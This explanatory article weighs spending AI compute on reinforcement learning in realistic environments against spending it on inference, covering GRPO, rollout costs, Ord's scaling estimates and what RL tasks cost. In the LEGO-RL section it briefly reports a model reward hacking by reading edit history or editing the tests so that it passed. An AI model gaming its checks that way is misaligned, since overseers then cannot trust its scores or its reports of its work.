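# Spending AI compute on realistic reinforcement learning environments or on inference

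## How reinforcement learning environments and inference each use compute

Large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text one token at a time. A token is about three quarters of an English word. Each token the model produces depends on its weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts. In early training, the model mostly learns to predict existing text. After that, a developer with spare computing power can use it in two ways to make the model more capable.

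Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model further by having it attempt tasks, scoring the attempts with a program, and changing the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. RL compute is all the computation used in this process. The alternative is to leave the weights unchanged and let the finished model compute for longer each time someone uses it. Running a model to get output is called inference, and inference compute is the computation a finished model does in use.

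The current wave of RL began with OpenAI's model o1, which the company trained on mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers. Developers have since moved on to office work, such as filing expense reports or updating customer records. In a January 2026 article for the research group Epoch AI, based on interviews with 18 people in the field, Barber and Denain define the main terms. An environment consists of the actions a model can take and the files, software or simulated world that respond to them. A task is one goal within an environment. It has an instruction and a grader, which scores the attempt and might be a set of tests or a second model with a marking scheme. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task. Some people also use "environment" to mean a single task together with its files.

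### One coding task, from bug report to weight update

In *LEGO-RL*, Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained an open model with 35 billion parameters on 2,699 software repair tasks. Each task consists of a written description of a problem, a repository (the project's files as they were before the repair) and tests that the repaired program should pass. The problem might be, for example, that a calendar program skips 29 February.

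A rollout begins with the startup of a fresh sandbox, an isolated computer that holds only this repository and the tools to work on it. The model receives the description and outputs an action, such as a search for the word "leap". A program called a harness carries out the action and returns the result. This exchange, called a turn, repeats as the model opens files, edits them and runs code. Early in training, with a harness called OpenHands, a rollout averaged about 47 turns and 43,500 tokens.

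When the model stops or hits a limit, the grader runs the tests on the repository as the model left it. The score is 1 if they pass and 0 otherwise. Du and colleagues withhold the tests until then and hide the project's edit history, because in earlier runs the model sometimes read the history or edited the tests. This is called reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing what the task was meant to require. An average rollout took 920 seconds, including 841 for the model's work with its tools, 22 for starting the sandbox and 36 for grading.

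The remaining step is to use the score to change the model's weights. A single score is little help in deciding which way to change them, because a 1 looks the same whether the task was easy or very hard.

### Learning by comparing attempts

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, gets around this by having the model attempt the same task several times and comparing the attempts with each other. Each rollout receives an "advantage":

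advantage = (score − mean score of the group) ÷ (standard deviation of the group + a tiny constant)

The update then makes the tokens of rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those of rollouts with a negative advantage less likely. With groups of eight and pass-or-fail scores, the formula gives these values:

| Successes out of 8 | Mean score | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
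|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none to score | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | none to score |

A lone success on a hard task gets a large positive advantage, and a lone failure on an easy task gets an equally large negative one. In the top and bottom rows, every score equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the weights do not change. The model may well have something to learn from a task with a pass rate (the share of rollouts that succeed) of 0% or 100%, but it can't learn it by comparing rollouts that all scored the same.

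A group whose rollouts all fail or all succeed still uses the full amount of compute. Eight rollouts at 920 seconds each take about two hours of sandbox time, and if all eight fail, the model learns nothing from them. With OpenHands, 44.7% of the groups that Du and colleagues generated in their first pass through the tasks were all failures or all successes. By the last pass the share had risen to 51.4%, because the improving model solved more of the tasks on every attempt. Training well therefore depends heavily on choosing tasks of the right difficulty.

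The method also assigns credit coarsely. Every token in a rollout shares one advantage, so a sensible search in the middle of a failed attempt becomes less likely along with the mistake that caused the failure. Training separates good habits from bad ones only over many groups. Developers also adjust the details of the method. In its *Composer 2 Technical Report*, the Cursor Research Team (2026) omits the division by the standard deviation, which can magnify trivial differences in behaviour when all the rollouts in a group are equally correct.

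### What makes an environment realistic

Mathematics problems are at one extreme in how much environment they need. Barber and Denain note that most need none, since the model uses no tools. The model reads the problem, writes out its working and gives an answer, which a grader compares with a key.

A copy of an office application needs much more. *Echoverse* (Pandya, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft Research project, rebuilds applications around a database that the researchers control. If the model cancels a meeting, the meeting has to disappear from both people's calendars, and a message it sends has to reach the recipient. The grader compares the database before and after the run, so it can tell a booking that went through from one that the model only reports making. Real websites are unsuitable because every attempt would change somebody's actual account, the site would slow down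 or block automated traffic, and nobody could reset it for the next attempt. Training may run the same task thousands of times and needs the same starting point each time.

An application only has to be built once to support many tasks. *CUA-Gym* (2026) describes a mock mail program that can start with an empty inbox, an approaching project deadline or a large backlog, without changes to its code. According to Barber and Denain, one such environment might support hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often supports only one.

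Realistic environments need more than lasting state, because real work also runs across several applications, takes hours, and changes while someone is doing it. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) introduces a benchmark (a set of tasks for measuring models) with all of these features. In one task, the model has to submit an expense claim by following a tutorial, operating an old reimbursement portal, working out the correct amount from messy receipts, and tracing the order through an email account and a bank account. Partway through, a new email arrives that changes the claim, and the model can resolve one inconsistency only by asking the user. The benchmark's median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours.

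Training environments now have the same features. In Zou, Chen and colleagues' *Cowork-Gym* (2026), from Alibaba, a second model plays the user. It can review a first draft and then replace the data table the draft is based on, so the model in training has to notice the change, reread the data and redo its analysis. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes RL on thousands of environments, each typically a workspace plus software tools, with every rollout run in a sandbox that can be reset to a fixed starting state. The simulated runs in Ge, Peng and colleagues' *Synthetic Computers at Scale for Long-Horizon Productivity Simulation* (2026) were longer, averaging more than 2,000 turns and each taking over eight hours.

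This kind of realism can reduce the number of scores that a given amount of RL compute produces. A mathematics rollout may use a few thousand tokens to produce one score, while an office rollout with a pass-or-fail grader can use a hundred times as many. Designers can partly offset this by giving partial credit (*OSWorld 2.0* averages about 27 checkpoints per task). The simulated software also needs its own machines, though these are usually cheaper. Patel and AJ (2025) report in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* that most environments run on servers with ordinary processors, without the expensive graphics chips that run the model.

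### Three ways to spend inference compute

After training, the simplest way to use more compute is to have the model reason for longer. It writes more reasoning tokens before it answers or acts, trying an approach, checking it and perhaps dropping it. Commercial models offer this as a setting, often called reasoning effort. Compute grows roughly in proportion to the number of tokens, and a larger model uses more compute per token.

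Another option is to run the model several times in parallel on the same problem and keep one result. If each attempt has a 20% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of eight succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁸, or about 83%. This is the best case, because attempts by the same model are rarely independent (they tend to make the same mistakes) and a successful attempt only helps if it can be identified. Tests can often identify working code, but picking the best strategy memo may be about as hard as writing one.

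Finally, a developer or user can allow longer agent runs, in which the model takes more actions with its tools, such as opening more files, testing its work more often and recovering from more errors. *OSWorld 2.0* does this with budgets of 150, 300 and 500 steps. In practice, the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, limits long runs. The Cursor Research Team deals with this limit by training Composer 2 to summarise its progress and continue from the summary, several times on hard tasks.

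Inference can combine parallel agents, long reasoning and many steps, which multiplies the compute used. Eight agents that each reason at length over 500 steps take 4,000 reasoning steps in total, and the next request uses that compute again.

### Why RL is itself mostly inference

A rollout is a model producing tokens and calling tools, which is just what a model does when a customer uses it. Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, split the cost of RL into three parts:

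RL compute = rollouts + weight updates + grading

Reinforcement learning uses inference to generate rollouts, and also to grade them when a model is the judge. Grading with a test program uses almost no model computation. Only the updates to the model's weights are training in the narrow sense.

Rollouts usually take the largest share of training time. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier measurements that put rollouts at roughly 70%, 85% and, for long outputs, over 90% of the time of a training step. Its own tests found 49% with fairly short responses and 58% with longer reasoning. *Each Prompt Matters* (2025) timed the training of a very large model with eight rollouts per prompt and found that rollouts took most of the time, followed by updates and then grading. In *LEGO-RL*, the machines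 that update the weights spent 41% of training time waiting for rollouts with one harness and 66% with another.

In RL, the developer has to keep generating new rollouts because each update changes the model, and older rollouts show how an earlier version behaved. Generation is also slow because the model produces each token only after the one before it. *SortedRL* (2026) attributes this slowness to memory, since the chip must keep reloading the weights and the stored context and spends much of its time waiting for them. An update can process many tokens in parallel because the text already exists.

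The label "mostly inference" describes how long the hardware is busy. The balance can be different when compute is counted in arithmetic operations. In the best of Wilhelm and Kao's small runs with rule-based grading, which used only two rollouts per task, updates took the larger share of operations. For long office tasks with many rollouts per group, the label seems reasonable as a description of time.

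### Reading a logarithmic axis

Charts of capability against compute nearly always plot compute on a logarithmic axis, as OpenAI's charts for o1 do. Equal distances on this axis represent equal multiples, so the step from 1 to 10 is as wide as the step from 10 to 100. Each tenfold step is one order of magnitude.

A hypothetical model scores 40% with 1 unit of compute, 50% with 10 units, 60% with 100 and 70% with 1,000. With compute on a logarithmic scale, these points lie on a straight line, score = 40 + 10 × log₁₀(compute). Each ten-point gain takes ten times as much extra compute as the one before (9 units, then 90, then 900), even though the straight line looks like steady progress. The line must also bend at some point, because no score can exceed 100%.

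If a tenfold increase in either RL compute or inference compute adds ten points to a model's score, the two lines have the same slope, but a tenfold increase in the cost of a training run is a very different sum of money from a tenfold increase in the cost of answering one question.

### The choice, and how far it is one

A developer with a fixed stock of chips has to divide chip hours between RL in realistic environments before a model's release and letting the released model work longer for its users. These two uses can compete for the same chips. Gholipour and colleagues note that rollouts run on the same inference software that serves customers, and their survey includes a system that borrows serving chips for rollouts when they would otherwise be idle.

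Inference and RL also help each other. Cheaper inference makes RL cheaper, because much of RL is inference, and repeated attempts at a hard task produce the occasional success that GRPO can learn from. RL, in turn, changes how a model uses its inference compute. Over the OpenHands run in *LEGO-RL*, the average rollout grew from 43,500 to 90,900 tokens, mostly through extra turns. The model reread a file after editing it in 98.1% of rollouts, up from 73.6%, and its score on a standard set of repair tasks rose from 64.0% to 70.4%. Some of that gain presumably comes from better judgement and some from working longer, but comparing scores before and after training doesn't show how much each contributed. Training can also teach a model to use less inference compute. Composer 2's reward includes a length penalty, shaped so that the model answers easy requests quickly and still thinks for longer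 on hard ones.

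## The case that inference gives the larger gains

Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, estimates in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025) that a developer has to multiply RL compute by 10,000 to get the improvement that 100 times more inference compute would bring. On this account, scaling RL has still been worthwhile, but only because developers started with so little RL compute. Ord expects most further gains to depend on longer reasoning, which adds to the cost of every use.

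### Two slopes in OpenAI's charts

The estimate starts from two charts that OpenAI published when it launched o1 in September 2024. Both show the model's score on AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American high-school students. One plots the score against RL compute and the other against inference compute, each on a logarithmic axis that spans a factor of 100. The points lie close to a straight line in both charts, so Ord can compare the slopes.

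| What grows 100-fold | Score at the start | Score at the end | Points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference compute | about 20% | about 80% | 30 |
| RL compute | about 33% | about 66% | 16.5 |

The RL line is a little over half as steep, which Ord rounds to half. An increase in RL and an increase in inference are worth the same when

RL slope × log₁₀(RL multiple) = inference slope × log₁₀(inference multiple)

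With the RL slope at half the inference slope, this becomes

RL multiple = (inference multiple)²

So ten times more RL gives about the same gain as three times more inference, and 10,000 times more RL gives the same gain as 100 times more inference. With the unrounded slopes, a gain of 60 points takes about 3.6 orders of magnitude of RL, or roughly 4,000 times more compute. RL still looks far worse than inference, but rounding the slopes more than doubled the estimate, even though the difference is hard to see on the chart.

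A fair amount of other evidence supports the inference slope. Scores for Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic's first reasoning model (a model trained to reason at length before it answers), climb about as steeply on another version of AIME. So do scores for several OpenAI models on ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of abstract puzzles. Ord doesn't present this slope as a law, since scores for some combinations of model, method and benchmark level off below 80% or climb more slowly.

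Evidence for the RL slope is scarcer, because companies mostly keep their training curves private. OpenAI showed one more in its launch video for o3, the successor to o1. The curve covers four tenfold increases in RL compute, the first three with o1 and the last with o3, and the AIME score rises from about 26% to 88%. That is 15.5 points per tenfold increase, very close to the slope in the first chart.

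Ord also has a check that doesn't need a training curve. If o3 had ten times as much RL as o1, it should match o1's scores with about a third of the tokens, and it does on OpenAI's chart. GPT-5 also matches o3 with about a third of the tokens on SWE-bench, which consists of software repairs, and GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The GPT-5 comparison is weaker evidence because the amount of RL behind GPT-5 isn't public, so Ord can only note that the saving would fit another tenfold increase. Successive models also differ in more than their RL. If better data or a better starting model produced part of the saving, ten times more RL is worth even less than three times more inference.

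### How much of the gain survives at a fixed length

Earlier that month, Ord had approached the question differently in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*. When RL turns an ordinary model into a reasoning model, the new model scores higher and also writes much more. Ord asked how much of the improvement would remain if it wrote no more than before.

To separate RL's boost at a fixed output length from the gains due to longer reasoning, Ord compared Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model, with the model it started from. He assumed this was Anthropic's October 2024 release of Claude Sonnet 3.5 (nicknamed Sonnet 3.6). Epoch AI had already measured both models' scores and output lengths. Ord drew a line through Sonnet 3.7's scores at different lengths to estimate its score at the older model's length. The gap between that estimate and the older model's actual score is the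 boost from RL at a fixed length. The rest of the improvement comes from longer reasoning.

| Benchmark | Gain at the same length (points) | Gain from longer reasoning (points) | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

The longer reasoning used up to 30 times as many tokens on the MATH problems and more than ten times as many on GPQA Diamond.

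Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI had looked at the same data and suggested that RL and longer reasoning each contributed about half of the gain. They measured RL's contribution by comparing the older model with Sonnet 3.7 with its thinking mode off. But even in that mode Sonnet 3.7 wrote about twice as much as the older model, so the half they credited to RL included some of the gain from longer reasoning. Ord's method corrects for this. Its weakest figure is probably the 92%, because the older model scored close to zero on that benchmark, where a straight line can't be right. Ord reports that with S-shaped curves the RL boost is still well below the boost from longer reasoning.

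Peter, a commenter in the forum discussion of *How Well Does RL Scale?*, objected that public models can't support this kind of attribution because the comparison mixes RL with changes to the base model, other training and evaluation settings. This is a fair complaint about precision, and the comparison covers only one pair of models from one company. Still, most of the hidden improvements would make RL look better than it is. If Sonnet 3.7 started from something stronger than Sonnet 3.6, the true RL boost at a fixed length is smaller than Ord's figure.

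The last column shows how much of the gain users have to pay for again each time they want it. It does not show how much of the gain Anthropic could have had without RL. Ord's explanation is that RL taught the model to make productive use of reasoning up to 30 times longer. The older model lacked this ability, so letting it write more would presumably not have produced the same scores.

### What ten times more RL costs

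According to Ord, developers scaled up RL so much despite its poor returns because doing so barely increased their total training compute. Most of that compute went into pretraining, the early text-prediction stage, and RL started out so small that a tenfold increase made little difference. In the table, pretraining compute is set to 1 unit. Ord gives the figures in the first and third rows, and the other two follow from the same arithmetic.

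| RL compute | Total training compute | Increase in the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 → 0.1 | 1.01 → 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| 0.1 → 1 | 1.1 → 2 | 1.8 times |
| 1 → 10 | 2 → 11 | 5.5 times |
| 10 → 100 | 11 → 101 | 9.2 times |

Ord uses the first row to illustrate the step from o1 to o3. For about 9% more training compute, OpenAI would have got an improvement that otherwise requires three times as many reasoning tokens, which triples the cost of serving its reasoning models. For a company with many users, that is an excellent trade. In the third row, the same tenfold increase in RL gives the same improvement, but training costs 5.5 times as much. Whether that is worse than tripling the cost of every answer depends on how much people use the model.

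The evidence that any developer has reached the third row is a chart from xAI's July 2025 launch of Grok 4. It shows bars of about the same size for RL and pretraining. Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not quite there but probably not far off. Peter pointed out that the chart has no numbers and doubted that it proves anything beyond an increase in xAI's use of RL. Another commenter, Yarrow Bouchard, replied that the argument only needs the two amounts to be roughly equal. Bouchard seems right about the long run, because even if RL compute were only a tenth of pretraining compute, increasing it a millionfold would raise total training compute about 90,000 times.

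Ord thinks RL would need a million times as much compute to produce an improvement as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 multiplied pretraining compute by about 100. Andy Jones, in work on board games, and Epoch AI both estimated that matching a 100-fold increase in training takes about 1,000 times more inference. Under the exchange rate between inference and RL, matching an increase in inference takes the square of that increase in RL compute, and 1,000 squared is 1,000,000. xAI trained Grok 4 on 200,000 chips, so a million times as much compute would mean replacing each chip with five data centres of the same size. Ord adds that the training run would use five years' worth of the world's electricity production.

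This figure is much less certain than the one for AIME. It combines two rough conversions, and the effect of any error in the exponent grows with the size of the jump. The unrounded slopes give about 280,000 instead of a million. Nobody could afford either, so the rounding doesn't change the practical conclusion. That conclusion does assume that the slope stays the same far beyond the charts.

### Whether RL raises the ceiling on inference

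A reader on one of the online forums where Ord also posted the essay raised what is probably the most important objection. The reader accepted that more inference often beats more RL on problems an existing model can already solve with enough thought, but argued that RL may also raise the performance ceiling, the level at which extra inference stops helping. GPT-5 with a huge inference budget is much better than GPT-4 with a huge one, and the two don't seem to be approaching the same limit.

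Suppose a model levels off at 50% on some benchmark however long it reasons, and more RL would raise that level to 70%. A developer who wants to go from 40% to 45% can compare how much compute RL and inference would each take, but no amount of inference would get the original model to 60%. Ord's exchange rate comes from the straight middle part of the curves, where both methods still work, and he notes that the lines are presumably parts of longer S-curves.

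The reader argued that if Grok 4's RL compute had grown 10,000 times from some earlier version, then 100 times more inference should let that earlier version match the finished model. Ord didn't defend this prediction. He replied that most of RL's benefit comes from making longer reasoning productive. A developer therefore pays for RL during training and then for the extra inference, so RL doesn't avoid a 10-, 100- or 1,000-fold rise in the cost per use.

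The reader thought most people would already agree with that, and that it was a milder claim than the essay's closing remark about RL nearing its effective limit. Ord conceded that the remark sounded stronger than he had intended. In *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Epoch AI also agrees that inference is often the more efficient choice when a model can solve the task at all, and adds that RL lets models solve tasks that they could not have solved before with any amount of inference.

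Some of the extra inference may also be no cause for concern. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* (2026) separates spending more on the same task from spending more because the task is bigger. A person also needs longer to write a report than an email, and that doesn't make them less efficient. Ord thought the distinction had some merit but wasn't sure where to draw the line. It affects how to read his figures, because the AIME results are about thinking harder on problems of a fixed size, while a model that has learned to do a day's office work will use more tokens than one that could only answer questions about it.

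The two also disagreed about whether users would pay for more inference. The reader expected them to, because longer and more complex tasks are worth more. Ord replied that an ordinary subscriber pays $20 a month, or a little under $1 a day. If the next GPT-sized jump takes 1,000 times more inference, the same use would cost about $1,000 a day, and Ord doubted that most people would pay more than $10. He allowed that businesses might pay 100 times more in areas such as coding, though he was sceptical. These figures don't account for falling prices. Epoch AI estimates that the price of a fixed level of capability falls by a factor of roughly five to ten each year.

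### Why the RL slope might be shallow

More money and effort won't change the slope much if it reflects something basic about RL, but it might already be out of date if it reflects how OpenAI happened to train o1 and o3.

Ord linked the slope to an argument in his September 2025 essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. In pretraining, the model learns from every token it reads, while a long RL rollout may yield only one score. Ord estimated that RL yields less than a ten-thousandth as much information per unit of compute as pretraining, and he thought it fitting that RL also scales badly.

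A commenter called Jacob spotted a gap in this. Suppose that a score rises with pretraining compute C as

score = a + b × log₁₀(C)

If RL gets only a ten-thousandth as much out of the same compute, the formula becomes

score = a + b × log₁₀(C ÷ 10,000) = (a − 4b) + b × log₁₀(C)

The whole line moves down by 4b and keeps its slope of b. RL yields little information per unit of compute, so it needs more compute to reach a given score, but each further tenfold increase in compute should still add as many points as before. The slope would be shallower only if information per unit of compute fell as training went on, and fell faster in RL than in pretraining.

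Jacob could think of several reasons why RL might give smaller gains. A pass-or-fail score carries less information as the pass rate rises above 50%, falling from one bit at 50% to about 0.47 bits at 90% and 0.08 bits at 99%. This may not count against RL in particular, since pretraining has a similar problem and harder tasks help. The model may also overfit. The longer it trains on a limited set of tasks, the less relevant its new learning may be to the benchmark. Jacob thought overfitting did hurt RL, but that more and better data would reduce it.

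The third reason is growing rollout length, and here Ord supplied some numbers. In the training of DeepSeek's open model R1, the average response grew steadily from 500 tokens to about 9,000. If rollouts lengthen in proportion to the number of training steps n, the total compute grows with n². A hundred times more compute then pays for only ten times more steps. So if the score rises with the logarithm of the number of steps,

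log(n) = log(√C) = ½ × log(C)

and the slope against compute is half what it would be with rollouts of constant length. Jacob generalised the result: if length grows as n to the power k, the slope falls by a factor of k + 1.

Halving the slope would explain a good part of Ord's finding, but not all of it. His figures imply that RL needs three times as many orders of magnitude of compute as pretraining (six where pretraining needs two), and longer rollouts account for a factor of two. Ord warned that the calculation rests on a couple of large assumptions, and it needn't apply equally to every training run. In Du and colleagues' coding run, for example, rollouts roughly doubled in length, much less growth than in R1. Developers can also limit this growth, as Cursor does with its length penalty for Composer 2, though Jacob noted that they have less reason to when data is scarcer than compute.

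Overall, Jacob guessed that RL needs 1.5 to 2 times as many orders of magnitude of compute as pretraining, rather than three times as many. A GPT-sized jump would then take 1,000 to 10,000 times more RL compute, rather than a million times more. Even with this much lower estimate, total training compute would rise 500 to 5,000 times if RL and pretraining started with equal amounts.

Jacob also expected the slope to improve as developers spent more. While RL compute was cheap, adding compute was easier than adding good tasks. Once compute becomes the larger expense, improving tasks is a better use of money than adding compute, and both should grow together.

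### How much rests on a few charts

Almost everything Ord says about the RL slope comes from two OpenAI training curves, both for competition mathematics. The first version of the o1 charts had no numbers on the compute axis. The November 2025 revision of Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* adds a later OpenAI version that gives relative amounts of compute and confirms the factor of 100. Neither version gives the absolute amounts or the lengths of o1's answers at each stage of training. The lengths matter because the RL curve may include some gain from longer reasoning.

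Ord argues that other companies can't be scaling RL much better than OpenAI, since their models are about as good. This is suggestive at most, because two companies can build similar models with very different amounts of compute, and outsiders don't know how much either used.

Epoch AI also objects to the small number of data points, and adds that the slope depends on the training method. It cites a controlled study, at much lower compute than o1, in which a better method had more than twice the slope of GRPO. If OpenAI or anyone else has since doubled the slope in Ord's charts, ten times more RL is now worth about as much as ten times more inference. Epoch AI thinks some improvement is likely, largely through better and more diverse environments. OpenAI also had little reason to economise on RL at the time of o1 and o3, when RL was a small part of the cost. However, Epoch AI is reasoning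 about what developers probably did, and has no newer training curve to compare with Ord's.

The charts measure improvement on problems that a model can work through on paper, so they give little evidence for or against inference in realistic environments. A model that has never used a particular accounting system may gain much more from practising on it than from thinking longer about it.

### Ord's position in 2026

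Ord has since moderated the forecast but kept the main claim. In October 2025 he expected one more cheap jump, from ten times more RL. The November version allows for "another jump or two" from 10 or 100 times more. In February 2026, he said in answer to questions in Tremlett and Ord's *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* that RL could grow about tenfold before it matched pretraining, and that companies had enough compute for another tenfold increase after that. He expected a noticeable slowdown from 2027 onwards and thought that compute scaling might matter about half as much for AI progress as it had since 2020.

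Ord's view that inference is the main thing left to scale also assumes that pretraining has stopped delivering large gains. A commenter named Sharmake disputed this, estimating that GPT-4.5 used only about 15 times the compute of GPT-4, compared with 100-fold jumps between earlier generations, so people should have expected only a modest improvement. Ord took OpenAI's quick withdrawal of GPT-4.5 as a sign that the company was disappointed too. If pretraining does keep growing, RL can grow alongside it without dominating training compute, which extends the period when scaling RL adds little to the total.

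Inference also has limits. Ord's slopes describe a single model reasoning for longer, and he notes that the usual curves stop short of the context window, about a million tokens in recent models. Beyond the context window, a model has to work from summaries of its own reasoning, and Ord guesses that the slope becomes slightly lower. Parallel agents do worse, since Ord found that ten times more agents are worth only three to five times more tokens for one agent, according to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 475*. Ord had earlier estimated that ten times more RL is worth about three times more tokens, so inference loses most of its advantage over RL when it is scaled by adding agents, although the agents do finish sooner.

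Even on Ord's numbers, a developer shouldn't put everything into inference. When returns are logarithmic, the gain from an extra unit of compute is proportional to a method's slope divided by the compute it already uses. The best split makes this gain equal across methods, so each method gets compute in proportion to its slope. In the February discussion Ord suggested a ratio of perhaps 3:1:2 for pretraining, RL and inference, which gives RL half as much as inference. In October he had instead suggested scaling RL by 100 times and inference by 10,000 times. RL's share of the total would then keep shrinking, whereas logarithmic returns with steady slopes imply fixed shares.

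Comparing the three methods by this ratio assumes that they produce the same kind of gains. Another commenter on the October essay doubted this, because RL in specific environments can teach skills that a model can't pick up from existing text. The commenter suggested that even if the abilities pretraining can also provide justified giving RL only 5% of training compute, the abilities that only RL can provide might raise its share to 70%.

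## The case for investing in better environments

Mechanize, a company in San Francisco, builds software engineering tasks for RL and sells them to AI labs. In August 2025 its three founders argued in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025) that labs should pay far more for such tasks. They predicted that within about a year labs would spend a few thousand dollars on each task for their flagship models. The founders have an obvious interest in this conclusion, since Mechanize sells to labs and plans no consumer products, but most of their argument is arithmetic that anyone can check.

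If they are right, the shallow RL slope Ord found in OpenAI's charts may be partly due to the tasks OpenAI used, and better tasks would produce more capability from the same compute.

### The compute behind one task

A lab with a fixed budget for tasks can pay engineers to craft a few by hand or use software to generate a great many. Generated tasks are cheaper, but they resemble each other more and their scores carry less information. Erdil and colleagues argue that the right choice depends on how much compute the lab will go on to spend on each task. They estimate this as

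500,000 tokens per rollout × $15 per million tokens × 64 rollouts = $480 per task per run

The $15 is the price xAI charged customers for a million output tokens from Grok 4. Erdil and colleagues use a customer price because the chips that generate rollouts could be serving customers instead. The 64 is the group size they give for DeepSeek's R1. The 500,000 is the average rollout length, in tokens, projected for mid-2026. Rollouts on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs, averaged about 20,000 tokens, while the newest training tasks the founders had seen averaged about 100,000. The projection multiplies the 100,000 by five because Epoch AI had found that lengths were growing fivefold a year.

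Labs also use the same task in several research and production runs. If a task is used five times, its compute costs $2,400. With 100,000 tokens, the same calculation gives $480, which fits the founders' claim that spending much less than $500 on a task was already inefficient in 2025.

Five uses per task may be an overestimate. *Don't build an RL environment startup* argues that once models have a skill, the environments that teach it lose nearly all their value, because the models can then produce cheap training data themselves. One person told Barber and Denain that a lab might discard a task once its pass rate reaches about 70%. But Kourabi and Patel (2026) report in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that labs buy copies of websites once and reuse them for later models. Both can be true, because a copy of a website can stay useful after any one task built on it is discarded. The $2,400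 figure is for tasks, though, so it would be lower if tasks stop being useful sooner.

### How much a rollout costs

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had reached a similar principle without knowing of the Mechanize essay. In *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up*, Greenblatt (2025) suggested that a lab could reasonably spend an amount on an environment that is within an order of magnitude of what it spends on the compute to train on it. But he estimated that compute at only $10 to $1,000 for a hard software task, based on 100 to 1,000 rollouts at $0.10 to $1 each.

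In the comments, a reader called jsd noted that five uses of 64 rollouts each make 320 rollouts, well inside Greenblatt's range. The disagreement therefore had to be about the cost of one rollout, which is $7.50 by the founders' figures. jsd didn't think 500,000 tokens was especially long for a rollout, because hard software tasks often take millions.

Greenblatt replied that labs also train on many smaller tasks, which need less reasoning, and that customers could easily be paying three times what the compute costs. He agreed that the gap would be much smaller for the hardest software tasks alone. The table compares the estimates, with 320 rollouts in every row.

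| Assumptions | Cost of one rollout | Compute per task |
|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues, 100,000 tokens (2025) | $1.50 | $480 |
| Erdil and colleagues, 500,000 tokens (projected for 2026) | $7.50 | $2,400 |
| The same without a threefold markup | $2.50 | $800 |
| Greenblatt's range | $0.10–$1 | $32–$320 |

Whether to remove the markup depends on what the chips would otherwise be used for. If a company is turning customers away because it has too few chips, each million training tokens costs it about $15 in lost sales. If the chips would otherwise sit idle overnight, the cost is much lower.

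The number of rollouts matters just as much. With groups of eight rollouts, as in the very large training run that *Each Prompt Matters* timed, the cost per run falls from $480 to $60. A commenter on Greenblatt's essay at the Redwood Research blog thought his estimate was 10 to 100 times too low, because a lab would want about 100 training steps with 100 rollouts each. But that seems to describe a whole small training run, which would normally spread its 10,000 rollouts over many tasks. A model would probably either master a single task long before its 10,000th attempt or prove unable to learn it.

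### Why expensive compute calls for better tasks

Erdil and colleagues describe tasks and compute as complements, meaning each is worth more when there is enough of the other. They compare a lab that spends $2,400 of compute on a $100 task to someone putting cheap tyres on a Ferrari.

A made-up example shows how this works. Suppose that 40% of $100 tasks teach the model something, while the rest have faulty graders or are far too easy. Of the tasks that cost $1,000, 90% are useful. The lab spends compute on all of them, including the useless ones, so

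cost per useful task = (price of a task + compute per task) ÷ share of tasks that are useful

| Compute per task | Cost per useful task, $100 tasks | Cost per useful task, $1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | $375 | $1,167 |
| $480 | $1,450 | $1,644 |
| $2,400 | $6,250 | $3,778 |

When compute is cheap, the lab does better to buy cheap tasks and put up with the bad ones. Cheap tasks and $1,000 tasks are equally good value at $620 of compute per task, and above that the $1,000 tasks are better. The choice therefore depends heavily on the disputed cost of a rollout. In this example, the $1,000 tasks are better at the founders' figure of $2,400 and at the $800 figure without the markup, but the cheap tasks are better throughout Greenblatt's range.

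Too little compute can also waste a good task. If a model succeeds on 5% of its attempts, a group of eight rollouts has only a 34% chance of containing at least one success, which GRPO needs in order to learn from the task. With 64 rollouts, the chance is 96%. A lab that pays $1,000 for such a task but runs only a few rollouts will often get no training signal from it.

Complementarity doesn't determine how much to spend on each. Suppose the lab could raise the useful share from 90% to 95% by paying $2,400 per task instead of $1,000. With $2,400 of compute per task, each useful task would then cost $5,053, more than before. The right price depends on how quickly tasks improve as spending rises, which Erdil and colleagues don't measure. They predict that spending per task will rise in proportion to compute, but the proportion could be one to one or one to ten.

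Greenblatt expected something like one to ten. He argued that labs already have an industrial process for buying more compute, whereas it's hard to increase spending on environments massively in a short time and still spend the money well. This is a reason to increase spending slowly, but he still thought a lot more was probably justified. A billion dollars, which he thought a large AI company could afford, would buy a million environments at $1,000 each or 100,000 at $10,000.

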